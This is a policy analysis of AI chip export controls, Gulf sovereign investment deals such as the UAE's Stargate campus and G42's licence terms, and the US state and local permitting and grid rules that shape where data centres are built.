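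Advance warning of an export control can also defeat its purpose. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, in December 2024, six months after newspapers reported that it might. Rhodium Group says this gave Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, ample time to stockpile the memory. A buyer that doubles its orders during a six-month warning gains an extra six months of supply.

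The risk of stockpiling is a much weaker reason for secrecy about AI services than about chips, because nobody can store up access to a model that runs on Anthropic's computers. An attacker who knew of a flaw could still rush to exploit it before the service closed. That risk can justify an immediate suspension, but officials could still publish the criteria for suspension in advance.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could place AI models above a stated technical threshold in its existing category for newly controlled technology, so that every developer would know which models were covered. Anthropic proposes scoring each way of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If officials adopted such a scale, they could suspend any model that crossed a published score. An emergency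 order could also expire after two weeks unless officials gave reasons to extend it, which would give insurers a time limit to work with.

Published criteria can change along with the technology. If the rule allowed exports of any chip with up to a fifth of the performance of the best American chip on sale, the limit would double when the best chip's performance doubled, without a new rule. Nvidia could then plan a product for China two years ahead, which it could not do when it designed the H20. The cap on H200 sales already works a little like this, because it rises with sales to American customers, but officials can still refuse any application below the cap.

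Criteria also have weaknesses. Companies design products to fall just short of a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20, and a published score would show attackers how much they could do before the government stepped in. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control and recommends several layers, such as limits on computing power and controls on access to models. More layers might well work better, but each adds a rule that can change during a five-year contract.

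The November 2026 rule applied immediately to new exports, which left little time to stockpile, but it gave existing plans some protection. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, qualifying shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, and companies can comment until 19 January. An operator with several sites still can't be certain which of them count as "linked", and that could decide whether it is over the threshold.

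## Why do governments trade chips for investment?

A government with money to invest can bargain over American export rules, while an operator in Malaysia has to accept them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has bargained most openly. In May 2025 it agreed to finance data centres in the United States, and the US government agreed to support a very large one in Abu Dhabi. Fourteen months later, American officials let Emirati government agencies and a short list of companies buy AI chips without individual licences.

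### What each side gets

A sovereign AI investment is spending by a state, or its investment fund, to secure AI capacity at home or abroad. The state may want a financial return, computing capacity within its borders, or more dependable treatment under the export policy of the country that supplies the chips. To get that treatment, it invests where the supplier country wants and gives up what it could have gained by investing elsewhere.

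Suppose a state invests $30 billion in American data centres that earn 8 percent a year, when it could earn 9 percent elsewhere. It then gives up $300 million a year in returns for better access to chips. If losing access would cost the state $6 billion, the deal is worthwhile as long as it lowers the yearly chance of losing access by more than 5 percentage points. If American data centres earn as much as the alternatives, the state gives up no returns.

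The size of the UAE's investment pledge is a poor measure of what it gave up for chips. It may have given up little, because some of the investment would probably have happened anyway. Before the May 2025 agreement, the UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to Semafor's *UAE’s biggest data center firm eyes US expansion* (2025). The chief executive of Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, told Semafor that the company couldn't compete without a presence in the United States.

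In exchange for chips, the United States gets capital from Gulf states and makes them more dependent on its technology. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that the Gulf deals opened "a trillion-dollar floodgate" of money for AI infrastructure. The sums so far are smaller. Yu reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, closed its first fund at $49 billion in July 2026. That is about 7 percent of what the four largest American spenders expect to spend in 2026 alone.

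Gulf money matters more to companies with less cash of their own. In January 2025, MGX joined OpenAI and SoftBank in Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States (CSIS, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*). In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

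### What the UAE and the United States promised

The planned Abu Dhabi campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, a year after the agreement. Construction crews have since finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

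The published agreement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only four paragraphs long. The United States promises to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the campus. Both governments promise to make Emirati investment in the United States more efficient and to set up a working group within 30 days. The agreement includes no sums of money, numbers of chips or penalties.

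The White House described a firmer exchange in which the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. This wording is loose enough that buying an existing data centre might count. MGX, for example, joined a group that bought the American company Aligned Data Centers at a value of roughly $40 billion. Such a purchase adds capacity only if the new owners expand the data centres.

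The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), does not make chip exports conditional on Emirati investment, although Yu describes the two as depending on each other. The rule mentions Emirati investment in the United States only as background. The promise of matching investment appears instead in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which reports that the UAE had "reaffirmed" it. An exporter can therefore ship chips to an approved buyer without checking whether the UAE has invested anything, but officials who thought the UAE was investing too little could change the rule.

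| Term | Where it appears | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies can buy AI chips without a licence | July 2026 rule | No end date, but the bureau can amend the rule |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do the same | July 2026 rule | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can do the same in the UAE | July 2026 rule | No end date, but the bureau can amend the rule |
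| Favourable review of licence applications involving MGX | Introduction to the July 2026 rule | A stated intention; each export still needs a licence |
| Emirati investment to match the UAE's own data centres | White House statement and July 2026 press release | No published amount, deadline or penalty |
| Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the UAE | Press reports | Absent from the published framework and the rule |

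The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic and CoreWeave are not on the list. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Applicants have little idea what the decision will be, because officials judge each case by American security and foreign policy interests.

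Even the firmest of these terms binds exporters more than it binds the US government. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026, four days before it was published in the Federal Register, and the public had no chance to comment first. Export-control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and delay, so officials could withdraw the permission just as quickly.

### G42's permission runs out

G42 can buy chips without a licence for 270 days, from July 2026 to April 2027, to equip data centres that should last for decades. After that, it must apply for approval again unless it has become a "U.S. company". The expiry applies to new shipments, so G42 would presumably keep the chips it already has. This gives it a reason to buy early, but chips that arrive before their buildings are ready lose value in storage.

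G42 has already conceded a lot. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed equipment from China's Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. By February 2026, it had agreed to build a monitoring system to let American officials check who was using its clusters. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment on possible transactions.

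TNW argues that American ownership is the only structure that needs no renewal. American ownership would probably help, since the exemption for American companies on the list has no expiry date. But that exemption is in the same rule, which officials can amend, and Anthropic's American ownership did not protect it from the order of June 2026. Selling a majority of G42 would also undermine one of the UAE's reasons for investing in it, which was to have a leading AI company of its own.

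### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia made a similar offer but has received less. Its state investment fund set up the AI company Humain in May 2025, and Humain promptly signed multibillion-dollar deals with American chipmakers. By November the kingdom had raised its US investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That month, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each to Humain and G42.

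The July 2026 rule then gave licence-free access to G42 but not to Humain. Morrison Foerster explain that American officials restored licence requirements for several groups of countries in November. Saudi Arabia has long belonged to one of those groups, so Humain depends on officials approving specific quantities of chips.

Money alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Saudi pledge was about 70 percent as large as the Emirati one. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for favouring the UAE, including its status as a major defence partner and its support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. G42's acceptance of American monitoring may also have helped. If these factors mattered, a state that hopes to secure dependable access through investment may also need to offer military cooperation or accept monitoring.

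### How long can a state fund wait?

A private investment fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. A state fund that invests the state's own money has no such deadline, and Yu points out that it can seek to develop a domestic industry and a diplomatic relationship as well as make a profit.

Suppose a data-centre company costs 100 to buy and would sell for 150 after five years or 300 after twelve. The early sale earns 8.4 percent a year and the later one 9.6 percent. A private fund near the end of its life has to take the lower return, while a state fund can wait for the higher one. MGX may be a little less patient, because any outside investors in its $49 billion fund will also expect their money back.

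Waiting helps an investor survive a temporary fall in demand or a slow grid connection, but it helps much less against a lasting policy change, because a longer investment spans more elections. If there is a 3 percent chance each year of a hostile change in export rules, the chance of at least one such change is 14 percent over five years and 31 percent over twelve.

Chips installed in Abu Dhabi in 2026 will probably need replacing in 2031 or 2032, when the United States will have a different president. Some Democrats, whose party will soon control Congress, have criticized the Emirati deal. TNW reports that at a hearing in February 2026, Democrats asked about an Emirati-linked company's stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. The testifying official denied any connection to the chip approvals, and there has been no finding of improper conduct. Still, the next administration may see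 the deal as its predecessor's private arrangement and feel less bound by it.

### A loan in Indonesia and a guarantee in Kenya

Chips are of little use to a country that can't finance or power a data center. Yu contrasts a project in Indonesia that raised funding with one in Kenya that stalled.

The Singaporean company DayOne is developing a campus of three data centres in Indonesia. The Singaporean banks DBS and UOB worked with Indonesia's state fund, the Indonesia Investment Authority, to arrange 6.7 trillion rupiah (about $378 million) of financing. If a project earns rupiah, borrowing in rupiah protects it from a rise in the dollar. For example, if it earned 1 trillion rupiah a year and had annual debt payments in dollars worth 700 billion rupiah, a 43 percent rise in the dollar would make those payments as large as its entire income. Payments on rupiah debt would stay at 700 billion.

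The protection is incomplete because imported chips are priced in dollars. A tenant that pays rent in dollars would create the opposite problem. Yu attributes much of the project's success to the loan's currency, but two large banks and a state fund would have made the project easier to finance in any currency.

The financing also did not secure the chips. Because DayOne is Singaporean, under the November 2026 export rule it needs the US government's permission to buy advanced chips and rent them to Indonesian companies. If its tenants are American companies that bring their own chips, the rule may hardly affect it.

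Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion project in Kenya in 2024. They planned to start with 100 megawatts of capacity and eventually reach a gigawatt, in a country whose peak electricity demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts. The project stalled over both the power it needed and a guarantee of payment. Kenyan officials described it as delayed, not cancelled, but by September 2026 there was nothing on the site, according to Yu.

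Such a guarantee would make a government the buyer in something like a take-or-pay contract. If it guaranteed $100 million a year for ten years and the country used only $40 million of compute a year, it would pay $600 million for unused capacity. The UAE could offer cash it already had, whereas Kenya would have had to promise future tax revenue. Kenya may therefore have been prudent to hesitate, even though hesitating has left it without a data centre for now.

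The main obstacle in Africa is a shortage of projects with reliable power, creditworthy customers and contracts that make clear who bears each risk, rather than a lack of savings. Yu cites an Africa Finance Corporation estimate that African institutions hold more than $2 trillion, much of it in government bonds and other low-risk assets. The shortage of suitable projects does not depend on how often American export rules change, so the Kenyan case shows that policy volatility does not explain every stalled data centre.

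### Who controls the compute?

A state can own a data centre without deciding who uses it. The landowner, operator, chip owner and customer may be four companies from four countries. In Abu Dhabi, for example, G42 is building a campus that American companies will help operate, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The UAE will have the buildings, jobs and rent, but Washington will share in deciding who may use the chips.

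Operators matter because a government can give orders to companies based in its territory even when their equipment is abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach in this way in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025). They searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024, first with the AI search tool Perplexity and then, where that found nothing clear, with Google and industry databases. After checking every entry by hand, they had a list of 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

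| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Percentages are rounded, and "from the host country" excludes American and Chinese companies. American companies operate less than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment because they tend to be much larger. Richardson and colleagues combined this share with another research group's estimate that 54 percent of world capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the US government could have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's compute.

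The unknown operators make this figure very uncertain. If American companies ran all the projects with no known operator, their share of foreign investment would be 84 percent and the worldwide figure would be about 93 percent. The 76 percent could also be too high, because China discloses little about its data centres. The search may have favoured American companies, because the Perplexity prompt mentioned partnerships with large companies, which attract more publicity than small local operators. Investment is also an imperfect measure of compute, and some planned projects may never open.

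The data end in 2024, before the UAE's agreement with the United States, but they support the agreement's main lesson about control. Host-country operators accounted for only 11 percent of investment, although many governments had promoted local data centres as a way to gain independence. Even so, a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control of it. An American order to a data centre in France could conflict with French law, and the operator would have to disobey one of the two governments. The United States may have more control through chips than through operators, because every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

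### Attacks on Gulf data centres

Having American partners can also make a data centre a target. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). In April, Iran claimed to have damaged an Oracle data centre in the UAE, but the UAE denied it. Days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video showing the $30 billion Stargate site and threatened technology facilities if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

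The best-known Emirati plans continued. G42's builders finished the first two Stargate buildings and began preparing for the next phase. MGX's fund closed $4 billion above its target in July, and OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi that autumn. This is weak evidence that investors were unworried, because much of the money for the first buildings was already sunk and companies seldom announce projects they decide not to start. Higher insurance costs or an unannounced decision to build the next site elsewhere would take longer to show up.

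The war seems to have improved the UAE's access to chips while endangering the buildings that house them. American officials cited Emirati support in the war when they eased the export rules. An American majority owner might likewise make G42's supply of chips more secure, but it would also give Iran a clearer reason to attack.

### Does a bargain make access more predictable?

States with a deal have some reason to feel safer. Emirati agencies no longer need to apply for each purchase, and in April 2026 the State Department repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access" to American AI chips, provided security was adequate (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). General rules have not been dependable, given the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule and the sudden licence requirements of November 2026.

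But Washington can also reopen the bargain. The UAE will lose leverage once its money is in buildings it can't move, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. The Emirati trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge. This may please Washington, but it leaves the UAE with less to withhold in a later dispute. The UAE would have more leverage if it released each year's investment only after that year's chips had arrived.

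The November rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the new licence requirement. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which sets out the rule, warns that the US government may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE's higher status therefore depends on how American officials judge its enforcement. Other states seeking similar treatment have no published terms to show what they would need to offer.

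On balance, the deal has made the UAE's next few chip purchases more predictable, but it leaves the 2030s unsettled. Government agencies and the listed American companies have gained the most certainty, and G42 much less. G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027. If the bureau renews it on the same terms, the bargain will look more like a stable rule. If G42 first has to sell a majority stake or make some other new concession, investors should expect another demand for concessions at the next renewal.

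## How do permits, grid rules and local politics change where data centres are built?

A company building a data centre in the United States needs approval from a city or county, a utility or grid operator, and usually a state environmental agency, though it needs no export licence for its chips. In 2026, these three approvals became harder to get in many places. Developers seem to have responded mostly by waiting or changing their designs. Moving a project to another state is less useful than it was, because several states that developers might have chosen also tightened their rules that year.

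### What a site needs

Developers usually seek several approvals at the same time. A refusal costs more the later it comes.

| Approval | Who decides | What a refusal wastes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or a special-use permit | City council or county board | Land option, early design and legal fees |
| Permits for generators, wetlands and water | Mostly a state agency | Surveys and engineering |
| Grid studies and a connection agreement | Utility and grid operator, under state or federal rules | Study fees and sometimes part of a deposit |
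| Tax breaks | State, county, city or school board | Little, unless the budget depends on them |
| Building permits | City or county | Detailed design, and site work if it has begun |
| Permission to switch on | Utility or grid operator | Almost everything except equipment that can move |

Some permitting steps are quick. In Texas, a data centre's emergency diesel generators may qualify for an air permit without individual public notice or a hearing, even when one site has more than 150 megawatts of them, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers.

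Grid applications have become more expensive to abandon. Under a 2025 Texas law, large users must pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show that they control the site and make a financial commitment, which can be refundable security for each megawatt (Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*). In March 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission proposed that developers who withdrew would forfeit 80 percent of the security left after the utility had covered its costs. Developers would have had to operate at their contracted peak for five years to get a full refund (Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*).

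Suppose a developer planning 500 megawatts puts up security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million, and withdraws after the utility has spent $5 million. Under the draft rules, it would have got $4 million back and lost $21 million. In September the commission adopted softer rules, which dropped a non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Developers that lose less by withdrawing can more easily treat their applications as options and let them lapse.

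A court can also overturn an approval. In 2023 Prince William County in Virginia rezoned more than 2,000 acres for a data-centre complex called the Digital Gateway. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice.

The worst time for a data centre to be stopped is just before it opens. In August 2026, 17 large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had cleared every stage except permission to switch on, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). They would eventually draw 6.6 gigawatts. The five sites that will house Anthropic's chips have about $10.6 billion of construction debt per gigawatt. If a tenth of the Texas capacity had already been built at a similar cost per gigawatt, about $7 billion of buildings was waiting for that permission.

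### Texas changes course, repeatedly

Texas had been one of the easiest places to build data centres. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to go there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026). On 10 June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make data centres pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need. On 24 July he praised the regulators' progress, but ten days later he stopped all new connections.

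*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) announced that no data-centre project could move forward until the commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had audited all those seeking a connection. Connection requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90 percent came from data centres. Each project must disclose its subsidies, its owners, its power and water use, and how it will limit noise and other harm to neighbours. In the letter ordering the audit, Abbott (2026) explained that some data centres had failed to answer an official survey of their power and water use.

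E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* called the order a "striking reversal" by a governor seeking re-election. But Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that ERCOT had already planned to audit some proposals, so the order partly brought forward and expanded existing plans.

ERCOT has postponed a study it was about to start of roughly 300 of the largest data centres, a group it calls Batch Zero. It told regulators it would miss the April 2027 date for the results and didn't give a new one. It aims to file the audit by 10 December. State environmental regulators resumed reviewing data-centre permits in November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026), but an air permit doesn't give a data centre a grid connection.

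Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections. She wants these to include union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements. The Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. If it passed no protections between January and the end of May 2027, the moratorium could last until 2029 unless she called a special session or relented.

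A developer who applied in May has therefore already faced a demand to pay more, a halt and a softening of the connection rules. The developer may face another halt, and the state has not yet studied the application.

### New York, Pennsylvania and the ballot

New York's pause began on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order stops the state's environmental agency from processing discretionary permit applications that were pending or incomplete that day for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can proceed. Facilities mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

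New York's order pausing permits for large data centres sets no deadline. It ends when the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on power, water, air and neighbouring communities (Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026)). Governor Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, and headlines called it a one-year moratorium. Developers will find a delay with no set end date harder to budget for than a fixed one-year delay.

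The state legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold (Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026)). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Hochul would veto that bill by the end of the year. Until she does, a developer who shrinks a project to 48 megawatts avoids the order but could still be subject to the bill.

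Pennsylvania has set conditions on data centre development instead of pausing it. Developers must fund their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The first two conditions are strict, but developers can estimate their cost. The third makes a state permit depend on local politics, which can change at the next council election.

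Local politics moved sharply against data centres. McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments that had banned or restricted them by August. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

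| Where | What changed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | No new data-centre connections until an audit is complete | Report due 10 December; next governor promises a moratorium |
| New York | Pause on state environmental permits from 50 megawatts | No fixed end; proposals on grid connections due by 12 February 2027 |
| Pennsylvania | Self-funded power, environmental standards, local consent | Enacted |
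| Arizona, Illinois, Ohio | Freezes on tax incentives | Illinois' two-year suspension covers new projects only |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Pause on new applications | County board voted for it in September |
| 41 local ballots | Various limits on construction | Nearly all went against data centres |

A permanent ban is the strictest of these rules, but in one way it creates the least uncertainty. Developers know that Monterey Park is closed to data centres and can spend their money elsewhere, whereas a developer with a half-built site in Texas has to guess what the rules will be.

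### Why residents object, and who pays for the wires

Residents have good reason to want limits on data centres. A utility that builds lines and substations for a data centre recovers the cost through its customers' bills over decades. If it spent $300 million on equipment to be paid off over 30 years and the data centre closed after five, $250 million would remain, ignoring interest. If the utility found no other user and split that sum among 500,000 households, each would pay $500 for equipment built to serve the data centre.

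The benefits to a town can be smaller than promised. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) cites a trade group's estimate that data centres supported about 78,000 jobs in Virginia in 2023, including indirect ones, but only 17,900 of those jobs were in running the centres. The largest sites can use an estimated 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. Power plants withdraw far more water but return much of it, while data centres lose most of theirs to evaporation. About a fifth of American data centres draw on watersheds already under moderate or high stress. Scott also cites a finding that 36 states subsidise data centres and only 11 disclose which companies benefit.

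Even large tax revenues don't guarantee local support for new data centres. Loudoun County collected an estimated $733 million in tax from data centres in its 2023 financial year, and its board still voted to pause new applications.

Regulators have dealt fairly well with the problem of power lines going unpaid for by requiring large users to sign take-or-pay contracts for electricity, which commit them to paying for a minimum amount of capacity for years. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved terms that require new data centres above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years. Virginia's regulators approved 14-year contracts for large customers of Dominion Energy from 2027, with minimums of 85 percent for power lines and 60 percent for generation.

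If a data centre reserves 200 megawatts at $100,000 per megawatt a year but needs only 80, a minimum charge of 85 percent of reserved capacity raises its yearly capacity bill from $8 million to $17 million. If its tenant leaves after five years of a 12-year commitment and no one replaces it, the owner owes another $119 million over the remaining seven years. The owner owes the same charges if a rule leaves the building empty, so minimum charges move policy risk from households to developers and their lenders.

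Strict terms also discourage speculative applications. AEP Ohio's data-centre requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after its new terms took effect. This can make planning easier for everyone left in the queue, since fewer speculative projects are ahead of them.

Virginia went further on 31 July 2026, when its regulators ordered Dominion to develop a way to charge large customers for the substations and lines built specifically for them (Lichtenberg 2026, *Capital alone no longer clears a site*). Households face less risk if the customer pays for construction directly, but the customer then sinks its money much earlier than under a yearly minimum.

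### Tax breaks and the next set of chips

Most of the tax breaks facing opposition exempt equipment from sales tax. Texas spent about $1 billion on data-centre subsidies in its 2025 financial year, according to Scott, and its lawmakers are considering reforming or repealing the sales-tax exemption in 2027 (Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development*). In 2025 Minnesota ended its exemption for electricity, while Kansas introduced one for construction and equipment. Iowa limited its sales-tax exemptions for new data centres to 10 or 15 years and created a property-tax exemption that starts in 2027.

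Repealing a tax exemption can hurt owners of existing data centres, even if their buildings are spared, when the repeal applies to replacement equipment. At a 6 percent rate, an owner that loses the exemption pays $600 million in tax on every $10 billion of servers, and pays again when it replaces them. Before committing to a building that lasts for decades, a developer needs to know whether the promised exemption covers the chips it will buy in 2032 as well as the first delivery.

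### Washington wants speed

The federal government has mostly tried to help developers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres and make federal land available for them. In October the Energy Secretary asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to take charge of connecting large users to interstate transmission lines, a job states and utilities had mostly handled. The change would have little effect in Texas, because ERCOT's grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

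Faster federal reviews cannot overrule a county that refuses to rezone farmland. Trump's December 2025 order sought a federal law to override state AI rules, but it excluded data-centre infrastructure from the override, apart from general permitting reforms. Morgan Stanley's analysts concluded in August 2026 that the federal government would keep supporting construction and that the real constraint was the accumulating local decisions it could not control. Congress is less predictable. A bill to protect electricity customers from data-centre costs has advanced out of committee, and members of both chambers have introduced moratorium bills.

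A federal attempt to speed up construction by overriding a state rule can instead delay it. Suppose a state requires each data centre to build its own power plant. A project would gain 15 without the plant and 5 with it. If the rule were certain, the developer would build the plant and start at once, for a gain of 5. Now suppose the federal government declares the rule invalid, and a court will decide next year, with even odds. Building without the plant before the ruling risks an order to close. At a 10% discount rate, waiting is worth (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5) / 1.1 = 9.1, which is more than the 5 from building with the plant now, so the developer waits.

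A developer that would lose more than 4.5% of the project's value by waiting a year should still build the power plant now. Smaller firms without a tenant lined up are more likely to wait, as are those whose power plant would cost the most.

Disagreements within one level of government can have a similar effect. New York's governor and legislature, for example, disagree about the size threshold. In Texas, one set of officials has resumed reviewing environmental permits while another is holding up grid connections. This favours data centres that generate their own power and can open without joining ERCOT's queue for grid connections. Households don't have to pay for new power lines to serve these sites, but people nearby may have to live beside gas turbines.

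### Blocked, delayed or somewhere else?

McGuireWoods estimates that local bans and restrictions have blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, had already published the same total in 2025, made up of $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. It later counted another $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025. Neither figure includes projects affected by the restrictions of 2026.

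Totals like these add up the announced value of each project, so a $5 billion data centre delayed by six months counts as much as one that never opens. They also measure what happens at the original site, even if the investment moves elsewhere. If a county rejects a $5 billion project and the developer builds it 30 miles away, the total still rises by $5 billion.

Local opposition sometimes makes a developer change its site or design without driving it out of the region. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council refused in August 2025 to annex land for a scheme called Project Blue. The developer continued outside the city limits with a design that needed much less water.

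The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, or 3 percent of the construction debt per gigawatt at Anthropic's sites. At the rental prices that Newkirk and colleagues used, a gigawatt of H100 chips would earn that much in about a week. BNEF must therefore have either left out most of the value of the computing lost to delays or assumed that few of the projects would otherwise have been running.

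Morgan Stanley projects that American data centres will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, before counting quick fixes such as gas turbines. This shortfall is distinct from the figures for blocked projects, with which it is sometimes compared, because regions with long waits for a grid connection would be short of power even if every resident welcomed data centres. The bank expected the Texas audit to disrupt schedules more than demand.

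The law firm Bracewell (2026), which works with developers, reached a similar view in late August, describing Texas developers as "recalibrating, rather than retreating". The firm has a reason to sound optimistic because it wants developers' business, and it made the comment before voters elected a governor who had promised a moratorium. Still, its view fits developers' financial incentives, since a developer with land and a place in the queue would lose both by leaving and might have to wait several years elsewhere.

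### The price of a spare site

Developers can protect themselves against rejection by pursuing more sites than they need. If each site has a 40 percent chance of approval and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n sites is approved is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. That chance is 78 percent with three sites and 92 percent with five.

Sites in the same state aren't independent, because a statewide halt would stop all of them. If the chance of a halt is 25 percent, each site's overall chance of going ahead stays at 40 percent when its chance without a halt is 53 percent.

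| Sites | At least one succeeds, independent outcomes | At least one succeeds, with a possible statewide halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 92% | 73% |
| 10 | 99% | 75% |

If a halt is possible, adding more sites in that state cannot raise the chance above 75 percent. Spreading sites across states helps only if the states act separately. By August 2026, Texas, Virginia, New York, Pennsylvania, Arizona, Illinois and Ohio had tightened permits, connection terms or tax breaks. Those seven states have about 44 percent of the data centres in Scott's state-by-state list.

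Spare sites suit large developers because the cost of holding one doesn't rise as fast as the project's potential earnings. Suppose each site costs $20 million in land options, studies and legal fees, and independently has a 40 percent chance of being approved and built. A developer that stands to gain $1 billion from a campus should pursue six sites, which give it a 95 percent chance of building. The sixth adds 3 percentage points, worth $31 million. A developer that stands to gain $75 million should stop at one site, because a second would add only $18 million of expected value.

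This can happen even if no official prefers the large developer. The shared risk of a halt narrows the gap between the two developers. With the 25 percent chance of a halt, the large developer should hold only four sites in the state, and its chance of building falls to 71 percent, while the small developer's stays at 40 percent. A large company regains its full advantage only if it can operate in several states with different politics.

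Deposits for each megawatt would also narrow the gap, since a larger campus would have to put up more money at every site.

Each developer gains by applying for spare sites as protection against a halt in grid connections, but together these applications make a halt more likely. If every developer applied for five sites in order to build one, requests would be five times what the industry intended to use. Utility Dive reports that experts think much of ERCOT's 474-gigawatt queue may be speculative or duplicated, and Abbott cited the size of that queue when he halted connections.

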